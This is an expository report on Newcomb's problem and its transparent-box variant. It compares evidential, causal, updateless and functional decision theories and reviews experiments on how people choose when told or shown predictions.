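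0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent pays, and would still pay if the experimenters asked for $978,000. The result does not require a nearly perfect predictor, because at an accuracy of 0.6 the two figures are $599,999 and $401,000.

A CDT agent would not pay $1 to look inside Box B. The predictor filled the box before the experimenters made their offer, and the agent will take both boxes whether or not it looks, so paying would only leave it $1 poorer. An agent that always takes one box, whatever it sees, would have no reason to pay either.

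### The ostrich

Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". He had the hidden version in mind, in which a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for what he regarded as merely good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example, because other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons that have nothing to do with news. Functional decision theory, for example, counts the prediction among the things that depend on the agent's decision procedure. According to cohesive decision theory, the agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life. Both theories may be wrong about Newcomb's problem, but Lewis's objection doesn't apply to them.

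Isaacs and Levinstein don't rest their case on Optional Newcomb, although it looks like a better example because the agent pays not to be told something. At the first stage, the agent foresees that if it looks in the box, it will make a choice that it now considers bad. It would prefer to keep the dollar and bind itself to one-boxing, but the game doesn't offer that option, so it pays the dollar to avoid looking, which is the closest substitute. People do something similar when they leave their credit cards at home, and nobody accuses them of willful ignorance.

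This defence depends on whether the later choice would be bad. An evidentialist thinks it would be, because one-boxing has the higher expected value at the first stage. A two-boxer will say that the million is already there or already missing, so the agent is paying a dollar to stop itself from collecting another thousand. The defence explains why EDT's advice is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the evidential standard.

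Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case with no later choice to guard against. Captors toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. It flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is sure that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

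If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90 percent chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be in a sequence of two reds, where the second red carries no information and the chance is still 90 percent. Or he may be in a sequence of green and then red, where the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50 percent. Weighting each occasion on which he might be seeing red by its probability gives an overall chance of about 87 percent. Paying is therefore good news, and under EDT he should pay if he cares enough about the difference of three percentage points. But the coin has already landed, and nothing he will do later depends on the light, so under both CDT and functional decision theory he should keep his dollar.

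This is a stronger example than Optional Newcomb, but it depends on a disputed assumption about evidence. Some philosophers hold that when people are unsure what time it is, an observation should change their beliefs about the coin only by ruling out whole courses of events. On that view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84 percent whether he pays or not, and EDT also implies that he should keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails if this view is correct.

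Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss Ahmed's 2021 reply that "ostrich-like" has several meanings. In some senses, every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. Ahmed prefers to reserve the word for theories that recommend altering your beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because swallowing it is no evidence that anything is wonderful. They accept this and say that the definition doesn't matter to them, since paying would be a mistake for John whatever we call it.

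### Does the news make evidentialists poorer?

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich. Frank Arntzenius (2008) raised the same question against EDT with a case in which an advance forecast costs EDT agents money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games, and Mary bets on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

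If Mary hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet brings $2 and the Yankees bet only $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. By EDT she should back the Red Sox every time, and her average result per game is

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Someone who bet on the Yankees every time would gain 70 cents a game, and Arntzenius held that a causal theorist would do this. Mary would do it too if she heard no forecast. So before each game, she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 to avoid hearing a free and perfectly reliable forecast.

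Arif Ahmed and Huw Price (2012) argued that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averaged over the wrong set of bets. When Mary chooses, she already knows whether she will win, so she should compare only bets made with the same knowledge. Among bets she knows she will win, backing the Red Sox pays more, and among bets she knows she will lose, it costs less.

Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, defended herself in much the same way when she refused to compare her winnings with those of people who had more money in front of them. But Chloe holds fixed whatever her choice can't affect, whereas Ahmed and Price hold fixed what Mary knows. If Mary's long-run losses don't count against EDT, an evidentialist needs to explain why Chloe's should count against CDT. Ahmed and Price can answer that Chloe doesn't know what is in Box B, but a two-boxer won't see why that should matter.

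Two more recent papers also challenge evidentialists over riches. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that average returns show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better than the other. He adds a case with a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He thinks this distinction defeats the usual argument against two-boxers, and he constructs a new argument from riches against EDT that he considers sound.

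### What people do when they are told

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky tested whether people follow the sure-thing principle. Eighty students played a long series of games on a computer, against a different unseen opponent each time. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each dilemma appeared three times among the other games, once with no information about the opponent's move, once with the information that the opponent had defected, and once with the information that the opponent had cooperated.

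The students cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16 percent when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know. Many students must therefore have preferred to defect if they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, but to cooperate if they didn't, which violates the principle.

Tversky and Shafir call this the disjunction effect. In their explanation, a person may have one good reason to choose x if an event occurs and a different good reason to choose x if it doesn't, but no clear reason to choose x before finding out. A student who knows that the other player defected can defect to protect herself, and one who knows that the other player cooperated can defect to take advantage of it. A student who doesn't know what the other player did may not think the two cases through. Croson (1999), in *The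 disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again when she asked players what they expected the other person to do instead of telling them. The effect also appeared in a game that was not a dilemma, so a wish for mutual cooperation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The Newcomb question came at the end of the session, and 65 percent of the 40 participants took one box. In the wording Neal quotes, the fictitious program had used their earlier answers to predict this choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. With the success rates participants were given, the expected value under EDT was 0.92 × 250 = 230 points for one-boxing and 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points for two-boxing, so the majority chose as EDT recommends.

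Shafir and Tversky thought nothing could justify this, because the choice did not affect the points in Box B. They attributed it to "quasi-magical thinking". *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains that magical thinking involves a mistaken belief about what one's action affects. In quasi-magical thinking, people act as if they had such a belief but would deny it if asked. A one-boxer of this kind knows the program has already finished, but still acts as though taking one box would help to fill it.

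The results don't establish Shafir and Tversky's diagnosis that the students failed to think things through. A student who thinks that other students reason much as she does can treat her own cooperation as evidence of theirs, but only until she learns what the other player did. If she follows EDT, she may therefore cooperate when she doesn't know and defect when she does, which is the pattern they found. Calling this pattern irrational assumes that EDT is wrong. The experiment does show that telling people what the other player did changes what many of them do, even when they would act the same way whatever they were told. Neal takes this as a reason to describe Newcomb's problem in concrete detail, since vagueness alone might push people towards one box.

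Neal also doubts that the 40 participants faced a true Newcomb problem. The session lasted about 40 minutes, so they had little time to deliberate, and nobody knows whether they thought the program's record applied to them. But the story they heard was not absurd, since Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports predicting people's decisions from their mouse movements with 73 percent accuracy.

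### Later experiments

The proportion of people who take one box varies widely with how the question is put. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites earlier results in which 74 percent of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974 took one box, as did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson. It also reports two new studies with imaginary prizes, in which participants read about a game-show machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake. In one study 84 of 99 people took one box, compared with 31 of 92 in the other.

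The studies differed in three ways. The second story added that the machine gathered its information before the participant arrived, which was meant to stop people from thinking that their choice could retroactively affect the prediction. The two studies also recruited people through different websites. Finally, the comprehension questions in the first study covered only the outcomes in which the machine was right, while those in the second were designed to cover all four outcomes. The paper attributes the difference in results mainly to these questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also described a predictor that worked from past data and still found that most people chose one box. That seems plausible, but the studies can't separate the effects of the three changes because they were all made at once. Both studies also excluded more than two thirds of participants, mostly for failing checks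 or comprehension questions.

The same participants then imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who follows Lewis should hope to learn that she one-boxed, since she would then probably have the million, even though she wouldn't choose to one-box. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second study preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. They don't seem to have taken both boxes because of the distinction between good news and good choices that causal theorists rely on.

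*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with real money, in which Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others read that a random device had determined what was in Box B. No real prediction took place, and participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. In the first study, 41 percent one-boxed with the AI and 26 percent with the random device. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42 to 45 percent one-boxed with the AI and 15 percent with the random device. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes when the device is random, so at least some of the one-boxing in experiments like these must come from something other than evidential reasoning.

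Naito and Shirado interpret the increase as a shift towards evidential reasoning and decline to call it irrational in itself. The participants' own estimates make this interpretation less certain. On average, they thought the AI was right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favours one box only if the accuracy is above two thirds. At 63 percent, one-boxing has an expected value of $1.89 and two-boxing $2.11. Some one-boxers may have trusted the AI more than the average suggests, but a typical participant who applied EDT to her own estimate would have taken both boxes.

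In another of their studies, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted two-boxing, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing became less common in this group over the rounds, but 31 percent still took one box in the last round.

Like Shafir and Tversky's participants, these participants learned each prediction only after they had chosen. The sure-thing argument is about what people would do if they learned the prediction beforehand. The 1992 evidence on that point comes from the prisoner's dilemmas, not the Newcomb question.

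## Can a predictor be right if the agent sees the prediction?

In the transparent version, the agent looks into both boxes, sees either $1,001,000 or $1,000 in total, and then takes one box or two. The prediction can now influence the choice, so an agent could react by doing the opposite of what was predicted.

The idea goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1976 and was published in 1978. Their Box B is opaque, but the agent opens it and sees what it holds before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes the passage and warns that "transparency" has another use in this literature. Derek Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome use it to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

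Gary Drescher discussed transparent boxes in his book *Good and Real* (2006). In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) credit him with a predictor that forecasts what the agent would choose after making a particular observation. In many other accounts, the predictor forecasts what the agent will choose, which is a different task and impossible for some agents.

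### Four policies

The agent may see Box B full or empty and can take one box or two in either case, so it has four possible policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* uses "conformist" for an agent that one-boxes only when Box B is full and "rebel" for one that one-boxes only when it is empty. This report uses "contrarian" instead of "rebel".

Suppose first that Box B is full if and only if the agent will one-box, which is how *On Functional Decision Theory* states the problem. The last column of the table lists the states of Box B that would make the prediction correct.

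| Policy | On seeing Box B full | On seeing Box B empty | States that make the prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one, gets $0 | Full |
| Always two-box | Takes both, gets $1,001,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Empty |
| Conformist | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Full or empty |
| Contrarian | Takes both, gets $1,001,000 | Takes one, gets $0 | None |

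An agent that always one-boxes will do so even if it sees that Box B is empty, which would make the predictor wrong, because an empty box means it expected two-boxing. To be right, the predictor must fill the box for this agent and leave it empty for an agent that always two-boxes. The conformist does whatever it sees predicted, so either forecast comes true. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine which forecast it will make for the conformist, although the agent gets $999,000 more if the forecast is one-boxing.

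The predictor can't succeed with the contrarian, who takes both boxes if Box B is full and only Box B if it is empty. Studying the agent more closely doesn't help. The predictor could fill Box B and correctly write "two boxes" on a note in a sealed envelope, but it can't show the contrarian a correct forecast before the contrarian chooses.

Let f(s) be the agent's act on seeing Box B in state s, and write 1 for both "full" and "one-boxes" and 0 for both "empty" and "two-boxes". The prediction is correct when f(s) = s, so the predictor is looking for a fixed point of f. The two constant policies have one fixed point each, the conformist's policy has two, and the contrarian's policy, f(s) = 1 − s, has none.

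A contrarian who finds Box B empty leaves $1,000 behind and gets nothing, so someone who cares only about money has little reason to be one under this rule. Someone who wants to spite the predictor might gladly do it. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with such agents by banning policies that falsify the prediction. This makes the problem consistent, but it also limits the agent's options in a problem about how it should choose.

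Game theorists have studied the related question of what players will do if they all know the outcome in advance. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) consider finite games in which players can see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They assume that the players reason like one-boxers, so each player believes that the others would have foreseen any move she made. They prove that exactly one prediction then remains correct when it is common knowledge.

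In one of their games, Peter can stop at once, which gives both players 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him -1. In the standard analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter stops. But if Mary believes that Peter would have foreseen her cheating and stopped, she can't expect to gain by it, so she cooperates and both players get 1. The theorem applies only to players who reason in this way, so it doesn't guarantee that a predictor will be right about a contrarian.

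### A forecast of what the agent would do

Drescher's approach works for all four policies. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the exact rule: Box B is full if and only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. The predictor needs to know only f(1), which every policy specifies. The predictor fills the box for the conformist and for the agent that always one-boxes, and leaves it empty for the other two.

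MacDermott and colleagues explain why this works by tracing the dependencies. The choice depends on the prediction because the agent sees the box, so if the prediction must also match the actual choice, the dependence is circular. Under the conditional rule, the prediction depends on the agent's policy, and the choice depends on the policy and on what the agent sees, so there is no circle. They add that the difficulty is statistical as well as causal. In a population of contrarians, it would be false that 99 percent of one-boxers find Box B full and 99 percent of two-boxers find it empty.

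The rule also has to specify which observation the predictor considers. A predictor could instead fill Box B if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it empty. The next table compares the two rules. The averages in the third column assume that the predictor correctly forecasts the agent's response to a full box 99 percent of the time.

| Policy | Payoff if the predictor correctly forecasts the response to a full box | Average payoff at an accuracy of 0.99 | Payoff if the predictor correctly forecasts the response to an empty box |
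|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $10,010 | $1,001,000 |

The contrarian does worst under the usual rule and best under the other rule. A predictor that examined both responses would also need a default for agents that respond differently to a full box and an empty one. So an agent told only that the boxes are transparent and the predictor is reliable can't work out which policy pays best.

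The conditional rule changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the predictor leaves Box B empty for a conformist, who then takes both boxes. The predictor was wrong, even though it might seem right to someone watching, because the conformist would have taken only Box B if it had been full.

The predictor's record is also harder to check. When Box B is empty, nobody sees what the agent would have done with a full one, so a predictor that left every box empty would never make an observable mistake. Arbital's predictor has its reputation because everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant about the forecast, and Arbital suggests that they were probably wrong about what they would have done with a full one. That inference relies on the predictor being equally accurate for both groups.

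### Why the predictor must be able to make mistakes

Some accounts, including *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, use a perfect predictor. Arbital deliberately leaves room for error. Its predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or is right 99 percent of the time but not 99.9 percent.

If an agent is certain that the predictor is perfect and sees that Box B is full, it can deduce that it will take one box, so two-boxing has a probability of zero. To evaluate two-boxing, EDT needs the probability of each outcome given that act, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. Here that is zero divided by zero, so EDT assigns two-boxing no value to compare with the $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

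An agent that reasons by logical proof has a similar problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the agent can prove that it won't take both boxes, it can also prove that taking both would bring $1,001,000, or nothing, or a billion dollars. Such proofs are useless for comparing acts. CDT doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so an agent using it can still consider what would happen if it took both. But the agent then has to imagine that a predictor it believes is infallible has made a mistake.

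If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, the agent can make sense of either act. If it takes both boxes when Box B looks full, it can conclude that either the predictor made a mistake or the box is actually empty and the agent misperceived it. Which explanation is more likely depends on how accurate the predictor is.

Suppose that an empty Box B looks full to one observer in a million. If the predictor is wrong once in a hundred games, an agent that takes both boxes after seeing Box B full should put the chance that it is really empty at about 1 in 10,000. Under EDT, taking both is then worth about $1,000,900, and taking only Box B about $1,000,000. But if the predictor is wrong only once in a million games, the agent's eyes are about as likely to be wrong as the predictor. The value of taking both falls to about $501,000, and EDT recommends taking only Box B, but this is no longer a problem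 in which the agent knows what Box B contains.

### Reading the stock market in Box B

If the predictor is accurate whatever the agent bases its choice on, a visible prediction can reveal future events as well as the agent's character. Arbital describes a trick that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent has until the end of the day to choose. It decides in advance that if Box B is full, it will take only that box if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, rises that day, and both boxes otherwise.

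If the agent now sees a full Box B, the predictor expects it to take one box, which means the index will rise. The agent borrows money and buys options that gain value when shares go up. When the day ends, it checks the index and chooses as it had resolved to.

An empty box is a sign that the index won't rise, so the agent could bet on a fall. This is less straightforward, because the predictor was forecasting what the agent would have done after seeing a full box. The agent has to be confident that it would have made the same resolution in that case, and that its own trades don't move the market, since with a full box it would have bought different options.

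Arbital notes that such information could easily be worth more than a million dollars, but the agent gives up money from the boxes to get it. Suppose the index rises on half of all days, the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, and the agent takes both boxes whenever Box B is empty. The agent then averages $990,010 from the boxes on days when the index rises and $11,000 on other days, for an overall average of $500,505. An ordinary conformist averages $990,010, so the trick pays only if the agent's trades earn more than about $490,000 a day on average.

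Tying the choice to share prices also demands much more of the predictor. A predictor that knew everything about the agent but nothing about share prices would be right about this agent only half the time. If the 99 percent accuracy figure describes only games with agents that chose for ordinary reasons, an agent that ties its choice to share prices can't rely on it.

### News from the future

The predictor in these games works from evidence that exists before the choice. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow considers an oracle, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball, whose reports come from the future. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about future events and is caused by those events. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter is not foreknowledge in this sense, because it comes from experience of past winters.

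Lewis wrote in 1981 that such cases are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In response, Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern proposed decision theories that depart from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. Jack Spencer denied that some kinds of foreknowledge are possible, and Huw Price argued that causation itself depends on the agent's point of view. Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT but exposes mistakes about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

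One case looks like a simple refutation of CDT. An agent can bet on a fair coin, gaining $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails. The oracle says that it will land tails. If CDT goes by the coin's objective chances, the bet is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

and the agent should accept a bet that it knows it will lose. Spencer's answer is that if the agent really has foreknowledge, the chance of heads is no longer one half. Gallow keeps the chance at one half but denies that the agent should use it here. Betting has no influence on how the coin lands, so in asking what would happen if it bet, the agent should hold the result fixed. The coin lands tails, the bet is worth −$50, and CDT says to refuse. This is a convincing repair, but it is a repair. Gallow allows that Lewis's own version of CDT, which does use the chances, may still be in trouble.

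Hitchcock's theory and orthodox CDT give different advice in a case about Christmas presents. Santa has left a toy for either the agent or the agent's sister, and a lump of coal for the other. The agent has to put a decorative sticker on one of the two presents, and the oracle says that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. Hitchcock starts with what the agent believed before the prophecy, supposes that the sticker is on the agent's own present, and only then adds the prophecy. The agent's chance of getting the toy is then 1, compared with 0 if the sticker goes on the sister's present, so the agent should choose their own. Orthodox CDT adds the prophecy first and then evaluates the effect of moving the sticker. Moving the sticker wouldn't move the toy, so CDT is indifferent.

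Gallow defends indifference by supposing that the sister chooses and that she would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. A sibling who could see inside both presents would think the sister was wasting her money, whichever present held the toy. Two-boxers make the same argument about a fully informed friend in Newcomb's problem, and an evidentialist will find it no more convincing here. Price would say that the agent does affect what Santa gave by placing the sticker. Gallow's argument is for causalists who reject that view of causation, and it gives them a good reason to treat the oracle as they treat Newcomb's predictor.

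Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, also defend the causalist's right to two-box in cases of this kind. They respond to Nikk Effingham, who imagines that his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports a nuclear war that kills everyone else. His friends can't change the past, but they could deceive him into believing there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back, so that his report would be consistent with everyone else surviving. Effingham thinks they should, and that even a causalist can have causal reasons to agree. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that time travel makes missing out on a good result look more absurd, but that looking absurd is different from being irrational. They claim only that these cases fail to refute CDT, not that CDT is correct.

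Foreknowledge causes more trouble when the agent's act does influence the outcome. A pauper faces a battle that he has a 90 percent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 percent chance of surviving without it. The armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may still need the armour, because he knows only that he will survive, not that he will survive whatever he does. If he is going to buy the armour, it may be the reason he survives.

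Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1, and let c be his probability that he will buy the armour. Gallow calculates that buying has a value of 9 + c and keeping the money a value of 11 − 9c. Under CDT, he should therefore buy if he is more than 20 percent confident that he will, and otherwise keep his money. Gallow considers it a defect in CDT that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do, but he points out that the defect is familiar from cases without an oracle. In a story from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus and waits there. Under CDT, the agent should go to whichever city they think they are less likely to visit. Gallow is right that foreknowledge didn't create this problem, but causalists still have to solve it.

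The oracle may also predict the choice itself. An agent can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that the agent will take $1. Gallow thinks the agent should take the $100. An agent that takes the $1 may have known in advance that it would, but it was still free to take the $100, and then the oracle would have said something different or been wrong. He compares this to someone who lies in bed knowing that he will miss a meeting and treats that knowledge as a reason not to get up. An agent deciding what to do shouldn't take as given any knowledge that depends on its choosing badly.

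Gallow says the same about a case of Stern's. In it, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells the agent that its lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke. Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If the agent then decides not to smoke, it gains evidence that the oracle was wrong or that it misremembers what the oracle said, and it may well avoid cancer. Similarly, an agent that sees a full Box B and decides to take both boxes gains evidence that the predictor has made a mistake. The cases differ in that smoking could still blacken the agent's lungs, whereas taking both boxes can't empty Box B.

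## Why would anyone leave $1,000 behind after seeing the million?

An agent that sees the million in Box B can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Under both CDT and EDT, it should take the larger sum. Two-boxing was already the answer under CDT, since it is worth $1,000 more however likely Box B is to be full. Under EDT, the answer changes from one-boxing to two-boxing because the choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing while Box B is closed, but $1,000 lower once the agent sees inside, whether the box is full or empty.

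CDT and EDT agents therefore take both boxes whatever they see, and a good predictor expects this. At an accuracy of 0.99 they average $11,000, while an EDT agent facing the same predictor with a closed box would average $990,000. Meacham reports in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that Gibbard and Harper used the visible boxes to answer evidentialists who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. People who take one box whatever they see will usually leave with a million and evidentialists with a thousand, so the question is as awkward for EDT as for CDT.

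Many people who one-box in the hidden version are not evidentialists. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class used EDT reasoning, and that many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in the box, an idea that policy-based theories turn into a rule for choosing.

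### What the choice was worth before the agent looked

Suppose the predictor fills Box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Suppose also that the agent will take both boxes if Box B turns out to be empty, since it would otherwise get nothing. That leaves the question of what to do on seeing a full box. Before the game, a policy of taking one box in that case is worth

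0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and a policy of taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

| What the agent does on seeing Box B full | Value before the game | Value after seeing Box B full |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

All sides accept these figures but disagree about which ones should guide an agent who already sees the million. CDT and EDT use the values after the agent sees the box, where two-boxing is ahead by $1,000. Policy-based theories use the values before the game, where one-boxing is ahead by $979,010.

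The predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect for this. One-boxing on a full box is the better policy when

R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

which gives R > 0.50025. With a predictor that is right 51 percent of the time, the one-boxing policy is worth $510,490 and the two-boxing policy $491,000. An agent that goes by policies would therefore walk away from a visible $1,000 because of a predictor it considers little better than a coin. Someone who finds one-boxing attractive at 0.99 may find it less so here, but the reasoning is the same.

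### Choosing without updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT) applies this reasoning to every choice. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across all possible histories of the world.

The first version is in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai models the agent as a program that takes a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions and returns an output. The world is also a program, but the agent doesn't know which one, so it starts with a probability for each candidate. Some of the candidates run the agent's program as a part. For each possible output, the agent works out how all the candidates would run if it returned that output, and it chooses the output with the highest expected value.

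An agent that updates would give zero probability to every candidate that conflicts with what it has seen, but Dai's agent keeps the probabilities it started with. When it sees a full Box B, it still counts the cases in which Box B is empty, and there are many more of these if it responds to a full box by taking both.

The agent still responds to evidence. If its response to a full box makes no difference in some possible world, that world adds the same amount to the value of every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. In Dai's example, the agent is scored on its forecasts of draws from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to give the chance of red as 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, as an agent that updated would.

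The two kinds of agent part company when a response to one observation affects what happens under another. In a game called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates will keep its money. Dai's agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth

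0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Dai's first version looks for the best output for the data the agent has actually received. A later version chooses the whole policy at once. In the formula that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives for it, the value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the best f without looking at its data, and then does whatever f assigns to those data. This matters when several copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A policy can assign a different button to each number, but a copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either button.

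An agent can also keep updating but use a different update rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that carries forward the value of possibilities it has ruled out, so its later choices match its earlier ranking of policies. They tested it only on the version where the prediction is hidden.

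### Supposing that the decision procedure had a different output

Timeless decision theory (TDT) starts from the link between the forecast and the choice. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, compares this link to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian display shows, although no signal has passed between them, because both depend on the same arithmetic. An agent's choice and a good predictor's forecast likewise depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so Yudkowsky's agent chooses as though it controlled that output wherever anything runs or simulates the procedure.

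This link is narrower than correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one won't change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this distinction to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, because the predictor works out what the agent will decide and the lesion doesn't. On their theory, an agent should take one box and should also smoke, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had argued no rational agent could consistently choose. They support it by arguing that a CDT agent able to bind itself in advance would gladly bind itself to one-boxing, because that would improve its chance of a million, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because that wouldn't improve its chance of avoiding cancer.

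What TDT implies is less clear once the agent has seen the million. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula evaluates each output given "the rest of universe". If that includes the contents of Box B, no output can change them, and the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theory had open problems, one of which Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have solved with the updateless approach.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, settles the matter. Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it observes x. The agent should choose the act a that maximises

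E(V | do(F(x) = a))

where V is the value of the outcome. The term "do" means that the agent supposes F(x) to be a, works out everything that depends on F(x), and leaves the rest as it was. When a CDT agent sees a full Box B, it revises its probabilities. An FDT agent responds by asking about F(full) instead of F(empty), and it doesn't treat the full box as settled.

Let q be the agent's probability that it would take both boxes on seeing Box B empty. At an accuracy of 0.99,

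E(V | do(F(full) = one box)) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

E(V | do(F(full) = both boxes)) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing has the higher expected value for any q. Taking both boxes is clearly better when Box B is empty, so q should be 1, which again gives $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

So an FDT agent can see a million dollars in Box B and still, when it considers taking both boxes, imagine a situation in which Box B is probably empty. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the agent can see the money, and that its choice shouldn't depend on what it would have seen if the theory had recommended something else. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that in 99 cases out of 100, an agent inclined to take both boxes will find itself in the situation it is imagining. That is true of such agents in general, but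 this agent can see that it is in the hundredth case. The reply persuades only someone who already thinks that an agent should choose as it would have before it looked.

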